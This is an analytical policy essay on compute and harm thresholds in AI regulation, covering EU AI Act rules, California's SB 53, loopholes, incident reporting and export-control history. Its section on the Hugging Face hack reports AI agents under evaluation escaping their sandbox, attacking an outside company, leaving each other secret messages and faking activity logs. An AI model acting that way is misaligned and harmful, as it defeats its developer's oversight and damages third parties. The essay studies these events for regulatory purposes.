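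The fraction can also leave a gap just above the main threshold. If company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25. But A's own model never reached 10^25, and B added only 28% of A's compute, which is less than one-third. The Commission could still treat B as responsible, because it calls the fraction indicative and the underlying test is whether B significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

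California's SB 53 has a similar problem at ten times the scale. Counting A's training, B's version would have used 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP and would seem to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing power "the person has used", and B used only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A court might attribute A's training to B, but the wording doesn't clearly require it. The same doubt arises if A and B belong to one corporate group, because SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies but does not expressly combine their compute. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute test would settle that case.

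Compute is a particularly weak proxy for what a modification does. Erben and colleagues describe a small language model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. For the larger Tülu 405B, a step that used roughly one hundred-thousandth of the original compute raised its average score across several tests from 58.2 to 61.2. A company could make a model much better at one dangerous task and stay far below any of these threshold fractions. Such a threshold is still useful for exempting thousands of harmless modifications, but regulators need another way to catch the rare harmful one.

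### Four loopholes and their proposed repairs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to make a model more capable while keeping its official compute total low. It covers the AI Act and the 2023 US executive order, and was written before the Commission issued its guidelines and California passed SB 53.

The first loophole they identified was that the executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. They proposed counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, in one round or in total. They derived that figure from a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Under that law, reducing loss by 2%, which they considered the smallest reliable sign of improvement, takes 14.4% more compute. The EU's one-third rule corresponds to a reduction of about 4% by the same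 formula.

The 15% rule would have created a second threshold for developers to stay under. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune it with 14% more and reach 1.03 × 10^26, and none of the fine-tuning would count. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that counting everything would burden the many people who make small changes to existing models. California counts everything that the developer itself adds, which avoids most of that burden without creating a second threshold.

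The next loophole is reuse, in which a developer trains a new model with help from an older one, for instance by distilling a "teacher" model into it. The developer may never release the older model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reuse could cut the compute needed by up to ten times, and suggested either covering every model whose teacher was above the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for models made through reuse. The Commission instead excluded the compute used to train the teacher. Dividing by ten seems too strict as a general rule, because in one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5.

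A developer can also expand a small trained model by adding new parameters and training the result. One paper estimates that this saves between 20% and 76% of the computation, and proposes lowering an American threshold of 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25 for such models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. The EU already counts the computation used for the smaller model, but it doesn't adjust for the saving.

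The last loophole they discuss is inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference per request can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute, and they propose adding the equivalent training compute to the model's total. This is their hardest proposal to apply because inference can vary with every request, so a model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. They acknowledge that monitoring would be difficult and that the cost of each request may discourage developers from using more inference.

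The adjustments for reuse, expansion and inference all depend on converting a technique into an equivalent amount of extra training compute. The conversion rates vary by task and change as methods improve, so a legislature that wrote them into a statute would have to keep several numbers up to date instead of one. It would do better to write broad counting rules and let the regulator cover capable models that still fall below the threshold.

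A general ban on avoidance is another option. American merger rules require officials to disregard any device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding notification, and to look at the substance of the deal. A similar clause would work against a developer that split one training run between two subsidiaries. It would do little about distillation or efficient design, because a developer can nearly always say truthfully that it wanted to save money.

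### Clustering below thresholds elsewhere

Companies in other fields adjust their size or their paperwork to stay below legal thresholds. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but they found an excess of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Roughly two and a half times as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. The economists used the shape of this break and a model of how firms choose their size to estimate that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% rise in labour costs would.

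Some of the missing firms may have been larger than they claimed. In 2010 the French researchers Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier compared official records and found that the break was much clearer in tax returns, where firms state their own headcount, than in payroll data. Developers could cluster below a compute threshold in both ways, some by actually stopping training early and others by choosing whichever compute estimate came out lower.

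American mergers offer a closer comparison, because companies can often adjust a deal's price slightly without changing the deal. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found about 40% more deals just below the notification threshold than they would expect from the overall pattern of deal sizes. These deals also tended to have contract terms that gave the companies more freedom to assign a lower value. A preference for round prices cannot easily explain the excess, because the threshold now changes every year. The excess appeared despite the ban on avoidance devices, which suggests that such a ban achieves little when companies can make small changes that look ordinary.

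Makers of AI chips have responded to a threshold too. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, American officials dropped the data-rate test and put more weight on computing performance.

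### Looking for clustering among AI models

No comparable study of AI models appears to exist. Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways developers could avoid a threshold but don't measure whether developers use them. Erben and colleagues saw no evidence that developers would commonly combine models to get around a threshold. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but this isn't evidence of clustering just below the line, since some were considerably below it and he attributed the lower compute to better algorithms.

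There are too few models to use the methods that worked in France. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about five would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. A 40% excess, like the one in the merger study, would add two models, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. Outsiders' estimates of a model's compute can also be wrong by a factor of two or three, which would hide any excess just below the line.

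Developers have more incentive to cluster just below the line if they would otherwise exceed it only slightly. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 instead of 1.05 × 10^26 raises the loss by less than 1%, so a developer gives up little performance to avoid regulation. Cutting a run from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 raises the loss by more than a quarter. Clustering is therefore most likely among developers approaching the line for the first time. In California, a company that has trained one frontier model has less reason to hold back the next, because it is already a frontier developer and must report serious incidents.

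Regulators could learn more from individual training records than from a histogram. Erben and colleagues suggest checking the hardware and design estimates against each other, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The second check would also flag honest developers with efficient methods, so it can only identify models to investigate. Cloud companies' records and protected whistleblowers could help uncover undeclared training runs.

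These checks start from a declared figure. A developer that notifies the Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. In California, SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model, including its release date and supported languages, but does not list training compute among the contents. A developer that decides its model is below 10^26 doesn't have to publish the report. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has started to ask for more, sending developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

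A modest addition to either law would require developers to file a confidential compute estimate before training and a final count afterwards. The requirement would have to apply if either figure exceeded half the threshold, so that no developer could escape it by stopping early. A final count of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would not by itself prove avoidance, but a regulator would have good reason to ask questions if the developer had planned for 1.2 × 10^25 and stopped with its chips still booked for another week.

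## Deciding what follows when the line is crossed

Filing a confidential compute estimate takes a developer little time, so a threshold that also catches some harmless models does little harm. If the same threshold triggered months of outside testing, each mistake would do far more harm.

Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the duty it triggers. In the earlier example of ten invented models, lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP brought in five more models, two of them dangerous. Let D be the cost of the duty for each model, and B the dollar value of the harm that the law prevents by covering a dangerous one. The lower line is worthwhile if 2B is greater than 5D, or B is greater than 2.5D. If the duty is $20,000 of paperwork, B has to exceed $50,000. If it is a $10 million evaluation, B has to exceed $25 million. B also depends on the duty, since filing a form prevents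 no harm if nobody reads it.

Lawmakers can reduce the harm from a threshold's errors by letting someone correct them. The EU's AI Act lets developers argue for an exemption from the heavier duties and lets the Commission apply those duties to other models. California's SB 53 allows neither, and instead limits the harm by keeping the duties light.

### The EU presumption, step by step

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk.

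The company must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

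With its notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds these arguments too weak, the classification stands. The developer, which has the test results, bears the burden of proof, much as the state would have under the proposed presumption for congressional maps.

A rebuttal has to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Low test scores are weak evidence of that, so the Commission has good reason to be demanding. But the word "exceptionally" fits badly with a low threshold. Erben and colleagues expected the 10^25 threshold to cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If they are right, good rebuttals should be fairly common.

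The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. Under one of these criteria, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. For models that power AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate model J in the invented example, a distilled model that used only 6 × 10^24 FLOP but solved 54% of the hacking tasks.

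The weakness of designation is that a developer below the line has no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to find the model first. The AI Office can ask companies for information and has a channel for whistleblowers, according to 高雅 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business site Yicai. Under Article 52, as published by the European Commission, a company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

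No rebuttal or designation appears to have become public by early December 2026, when the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually appear there. A successful rebuttal would be harder to notice because the model would not be listed. Companies also have a commercial reason not to attempt a rebuttal, since they would have to persuade a regulator that their model is less advanced than the leading models while telling customers otherwise.

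### California's two tiers

SB 53 uses one number to decide who is covered and another to add duties.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a short report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Also had revenue above $500 million last year, counting affiliates | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarize risk assessments and the role of outside testers; send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally |

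For models below the compute line, the law only encourages developers to report incidents.

Companies' inability to rebut their coverage does little harm. A small company covered by mistake has to publish details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, most of which it would probably put on its website anyway. Even for a large developer, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. The lack of a power to designate matters more in a law meant to gather evidence.

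### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 also contains harm thresholds, which measure the damage an event does or might do. The California Legislature defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

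In July 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's cutoff as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators lowered the death threshold to 50 before passing the bill.

The words "single incident" can matter as much as either figure. If a model carried out ten thefts of $200 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no theft would exceed $1 billion. The outcome would depend on whether a court treated the thefts as one incident or ten.

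Large developers have to plan for catastrophic risks, and a high cutoff makes sense for that purpose because it keeps their attention on the worst outcomes. The same definition works much less well for limiting which incidents developers must report, because officials would learn of 50 deaths even without a report.

SB 53 lists four categories of "critical safety incident". Two of them require harm to only one person, but even that requirement excludes many warning signs. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category.

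| Kind of incident | Harm required | Did the Hugging Face hack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
| Developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | None, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

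### Which threshold the Hugging Face hack missed

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in about four days, according to a Politico report quoted in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for an August 10 hearing. At that hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives incident reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". It is unclear from the quote, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which threshold he meant.

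Others have offered at least three explanations. The Assembly's paper described the law as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, which would make the lack of harm decisive. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the harm requirement similarly, but added that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, blamed the 10^26 compute threshold.

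The statute's compute test comes before any question about the incident itself. A developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so McCandlish's explanation works only if every model involved was at or below 10^26 FLOP. At least two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the compute for either. The California government review that 진 described, apparently the state's November 2026 report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, supports McCandlish's explanation for some breaches but doesn't establish how much compute OpenAI used for these models.

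The wording of SB 53 creates another problem for models still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. If a model misbehaves at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, partway through a run of 3 × 10^26, it doesn't seem to be a frontier model yet.

If at least one of OpenAI's models was above the line, the lack of death, injury or enormous damage rules out the first three categories but not the fourth, which the Assembly's paper left out. The evaluation exception appears only in the fourth category and covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. Because OpenAI was testing hacking, the exception probably did not apply, and KQED's explanation is too broad.

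In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, and thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest requirement to meet, because the hack had caused limited financial harm and no injuries. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported new evidence of deception. According to Mission Local, some of the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

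Snow had spoken before that report came out. The fourth category also requires evidence of risk rather than actual harm, and the statute lists an autonomous cyberattack as catastrophic conduct. A court could reasonably find that 700 agents attacking a company without instructions showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. It could also agree with Cal OES, because the statute doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as "material". The best reading is that the hack clearly did not meet the three harm tests and arguably met the fourth. If all the models were below the compute line, however, none of the four applied.

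State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. His claim assumes the models were above 10^26 FLOP, because SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, used the same cutoff. New York and Illinois would not have covered the hack more easily, since Arnold and Llerena found that both states define critical safety incidents exactly as California does.

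### How much should developers have to report?

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that legislators did not intend companies to report every cybersecurity problem. The concern is reasonable, because AI companies suffer phishing attacks and stolen passwords like other companies, and an office that receives thousands of these reports may miss the important one. With a narrow definition, a company can also know during an emergency whether it has to stop and call the state.

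SB 53's definition is narrow but not especially clear. To decide whether to report, a company has to work out what counts as deception by a model and whether the event shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that answering those questions usually requires an investigation, which is what the report should prompt. They would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and safety failures, even when nobody has been harmed. They would keep narrow triggers for more onerous disclosures.

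The argument for a broad trigger is strong because California requires little of developers. A report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers normally have 15 days to file, and Cal OES can keep reports confidential. If the duty costs a few thousand dollars, a false alarm costs little, so the trigger can be broad. California has instead attached this duty, which is one of its lightest, to one of its highest thresholds.

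Suppose, using invented figures, that a broad trigger produced 400 reports a year and only four were important. Reading them all at four hours each would take 1,600 hours, less than one full-time employee's year. Investigating the four important incidents would take much longer, but the office would have to receive many thousands of reports before reading them became the main expense. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early decisions that will shape how it manages AI risks for years.

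Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a duty to report. OpenAI let METR and Redwood study only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Companies that disclose incidents attract criticism that silent ones avoid. Under a broad duty to report, a company's silence would be better evidence that nothing had happened.

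OpenAI has proposed its own trigger. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover another incident like the Hugging Face hack, but not a model that secretly disabled its own developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else. It would also miss models trained with less than 10^26 operations unless legislators changed the definition of a frontier model.

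The EU has a broader trigger. Its code of practice, which DLA Piper (2025) describes as a set of measures that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model, with no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Even so, according to 高雅, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog. The hack happened a few weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated events of this kind as the first test of the Commission's enforcement powers.

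A drafter could combine the two approaches by requiring a short notice for a broad class of incidents and a full report only when officials ask for one or the incident is serious. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for cases where rapid reporting would distract a company from containing the problem. The short notice should not depend on a harm threshold. Officials could use a harm threshold for the full report, so that any death would require one, but a company should not be exempt just because nobody had died.

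### What California's November report would change

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* grew out of an executive order that Governor Newsom issued in September. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the "kill switch", according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The Governor of California summarized the report's main recommendations:

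- baseline standards set by the state for all AI companies
- independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
- verified plans for containing and shutting down models, with state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input

The harm definition and the compute line are the two plausible reasons that the Hugging Face hack fell outside the law. Wider reporting would address the first, and standards for all companies would address the second. The Legislature needs to make both changes. If it removed the harm requirement but kept the duty tied to frontier models, developers could still stay silent about incidents involving a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If it lowered the compute line but kept the four categories, developers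 would have to monitor more models but would still have to report almost no incidents.

Baseline standards for every company are workable only if they impose little burden. Requiring every company to report any attack by its model on an outsider would cost a two-person startup almost nothing in a normal year, but independent testing at every stage could cost it more than developing the model did. Legislators who adopt the testing recommendation will probably again need a size, compute or capability threshold to decide which companies must pay for it.

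An emergency shutdown is at the other extreme. If officials wrongly shut down a widely used model, its customers could within minutes lose a service they depend on. If officials wrongly waited, an attack could continue. Neither 10^26 FLOP nor $1 billion in damage is a good trigger for such an order, since most models above the compute line are not causing an emergency, and an order issued after the damage would come too late to prevent it. Officials would need evidence about what a particular model is doing. The Legislature could limit the harm from mistakes by making an order expire after a few days unless the state persuaded a court to extend it.

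Developers already attach heavy consequences to some of their own capability thresholds. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. A company can quickly reverse such a pause if its test was wrong, so a rough threshold is easier to tolerate in company policy than in a state order.

The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement will require another number, or at least a definition. AI already helps researchers write code and run experiments, so a cap has to distinguish that help from a model designing its successor. Possible measures include the share of research decisions that no human reviewed and the amount of compute under a model's control, but an outsider would find both hard to check. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom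 America, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI described the recommendation as a ban, whereas the Governor's office calls it a power to cap. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. Legislators will have to decide whether they mean to ban recursive self-improvement or to create a power to cap it.

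## Revising the line: why AI thresholds age faster than electoral ones

Any AI threshold that California's legislators write into law in 2027 will start to go out of date immediately. Electoral cutoffs age much more slowly. States normally keep a map for ten years. Stephanopoulos and McGhee derived their cutoffs from four decades of elections, so one more election changes the record only a little.

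Several states, including Texas and California, redrew their congressional maps mid-decade in 2025 and 2026. This shortens the life of a map but has little effect on the cutoffs. A court wants to know whether a map will keep favouring the same party in the decade's four remaining elections. If legislators replace the map after two elections, only one of those four uses it. The map then has less chance to start favouring the other party, so a court could be equally confident with a somewhat smaller gap.

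A compute threshold can be badly out of date within two years. Developers keep increasing the compute for their largest models, while the compute needed for any given level of capability keeps falling.

### Two drifts in opposite directions

Developers have increased the training compute of leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold), doubling it every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Their spending on training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more models every year, as Kumar and Manning forecast.

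This growth may slow. Developers have been lengthening their training runs by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers added chips faster.

Growth in training compute may have slowed already. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Another year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But labs usually keep their totals secret, so someone may have completed a run that large without outsiders knowing.

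Estimates of the second drift vary much more. An older estimate, based on models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, but from the falling price of running models rather than the compute used to train them.

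Newer data suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks models from 2023 to 2025 that matched an existing level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. It estimates a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year. This catch-up rate matters most for a threshold because it describes the fall in the compute a newcomer needs to reproduce an ability that regulators already consider dangerous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds falls from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls its method "quite unreliable".

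In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He explains that nobody can estimate this much more precisely because doing so requires each model's training compute, which is often secret, and a capability score that stays useful for years, which few benchmarks provide. Researchers end up fitting lines to a handful of models, and one such line implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year.

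The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 |

Even at the older threefold rate, a model that now needs 10^26 FLOP would need only about 4 × 10^24 three years later, well below the EU's threshold. The faster rates are hard to believe over long periods. Ho points out that if the compute needed fell tenfold each year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs.

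*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 may have come from two changes that help more as models get bigger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. In one of the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

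If this pattern holds, small developers gain less from new methods than the averages suggest, and a fixed threshold goes out of date more slowly. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying them to today's models means extrapolating far beyond the tested range. Better training data also accounts for much of the progress, and small developers can benefit from that through distillation.

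The two drifts require opposite revisions. A threshold of 10^26 would have to rise 125-fold in three years, to about 1.3 × 10^28, to keep covering only models close to the largest. It would have to fall 27-fold over the same period, to 3.7 × 10^24, to keep covering models as capable as today's 10^26 models. The two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Saying only that the threshold should "keep up with technology" therefore leaves unclear whether lawmakers should raise or lower it.

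Lowering the threshold also stops working eventually. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose training such a model takes 10^26 FLOP today. A card that sustains 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If the compute required fell threefold each year, a year on that card would be enough to train the model in a little over nine years, or in four and a half if it fell tenfold. These estimates ignore the card's limited memory, but also any improvement in cards.

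### The pace in 2026

Yearly averages can also hide sudden changes. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

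In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, part of the recent pace reflects catching up and won't last.

The measurements may also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small sample, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into pieces. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

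The uneven pace of AI progress makes it hard to write a rate of progress into law. A formula fitted to 2022–2025 would have far underestimated progress in 2026, and one fitted to 2026 may overestimate it in 2028.

### Where the comparison with electoral maps fails

The efficiency gap ages slowly partly because it is a ratio, so it stays on the same scale when a state's population doubles. A FLOP threshold is an absolute number, so it goes out of date quickly as the compute used to train models grows, much like a fixed dollar amount in a country with 400% inflation.

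The efficiency gap also directly measures the alleged harm, which is one party's advantage in turning votes into seats. People disagree about whether a gap of 8% is unfair, but new technology won't change how many seats it represents. Compute is only indirectly related to harm, through the model's capabilities. More efficient training produces more capable models with the same compute, and better defences against hacking or disease reduce the harm that a given capability can cause. A compute threshold can therefore become wrong even if lawmakers' view of acceptable danger stays the same.

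Judges use the efficiency gap to assess a finished map and can look at real election results before deciding, so the test can be slow and accurate. Regulators use compute to sort models before anyone can test them, so they need an early answer, which they can correct later by testing the models the threshold covers.

Stephanopoulos and McGhee could expect the pattern in past elections to persist, but a compute threshold derived from the leading models of 2023 would have relied on a handful of models that were obsolete by 2026. Copying the efficiency gap's method of picking a percentile would therefore produce a compute threshold that was soon out of date.

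### Computer export limits, 1992 to 2006

The closest precedent for a compute threshold comes from American export controls. Officials worried that other countries would use fast computers to design weapons, so exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed. The government counted speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. (This was a rate, unlike the total FLOP in AI laws.)

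*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the export-control limit on computers from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994. In 1996 the government divided countries into tiers. Exporters to countries including China, Russia, India and Pakistan needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers or above 2,000 MTOPS to military ones.

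American computers then turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute, and Congress intervened. It required exporters to give advance notice before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to such countries. The President could raise the threshold, but had to justify the change in a report to Congress that covered whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the newly permitted machines would have, and how those uses would affect national security. At first, a higher threshold could take effect only six months after the report.

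| Announced | Licence threshold for countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (civilian), 6,500 (military) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | New threshold in weighted teraflops |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold from 1996 to 2002, while AI training compute grows that much in about two years. The limits still fell behind ordinary technology. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the civilian limit of 1996 would have applied to many of them. Officials also had to check how buyers were using exported computers, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for machines no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

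Buyers could get around the limit by linking slower computers together. Twenty desktops at 10,000 MTOPS each had a combined theoretical speed above the 2002 limit, although a cluster works less efficiently than a single machine. A congressional committee found that Chinese users were already clustering lower-end computers in the 1990s.

Congressional auditors at what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the reasons for nearly every increase. The 1996 limits relied on a government-commissioned Stanford study. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that these computers had become uncontrollable, and that it hadn't assessed what countries of concern could do with them. In testimony two years later, *Export Controls* (2000), GAO said the government had not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each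 level of performance.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the jump to 85,000 was "not adequately justified". The President's report acknowledged clustering but did not cover all the significant military uses of the newly permitted machines. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO asked for a more thorough analysis of the jump to 190,000.

In January 2001, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the law required him to keep them. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements.

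The government eventually replaced MTOPS. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted "adjusted peak performance", which measures how fast a computer can add and multiply high-precision numbers, in weighted teraflops. The President adopted a new formula and threshold in February 2006. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report still did not fully address the three questions Congress had asked in the 1990s. GAO had also reported earlier that the agencies studied only a limited number of alternatives to MTOPS.

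American officials thus revised the number repeatedly but never explained its purpose to the auditors' satisfaction. They raised it mostly because fast computers had become widely available. Wide availability is a good reason to think a limit has become unenforceable, but it doesn't show that the newly permitted machines are harmless. The President had to justify increases in a report, but could publish a weak justification and raise the limit anyway. Regulators who raise an AI threshold because too many models exceed it could make the same mistake of treating how common a technology is as evidence that it is safe.

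### Changing the measure instead of the number

Pachocki's proposal to base limits on loss would similarly change the measure for AI. Loss falls when developers use more compute or find better pretraining methods, so regulators would not have to lower a loss threshold each time pretraining became more efficient. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thinks loss is a much better measure than compute alone.

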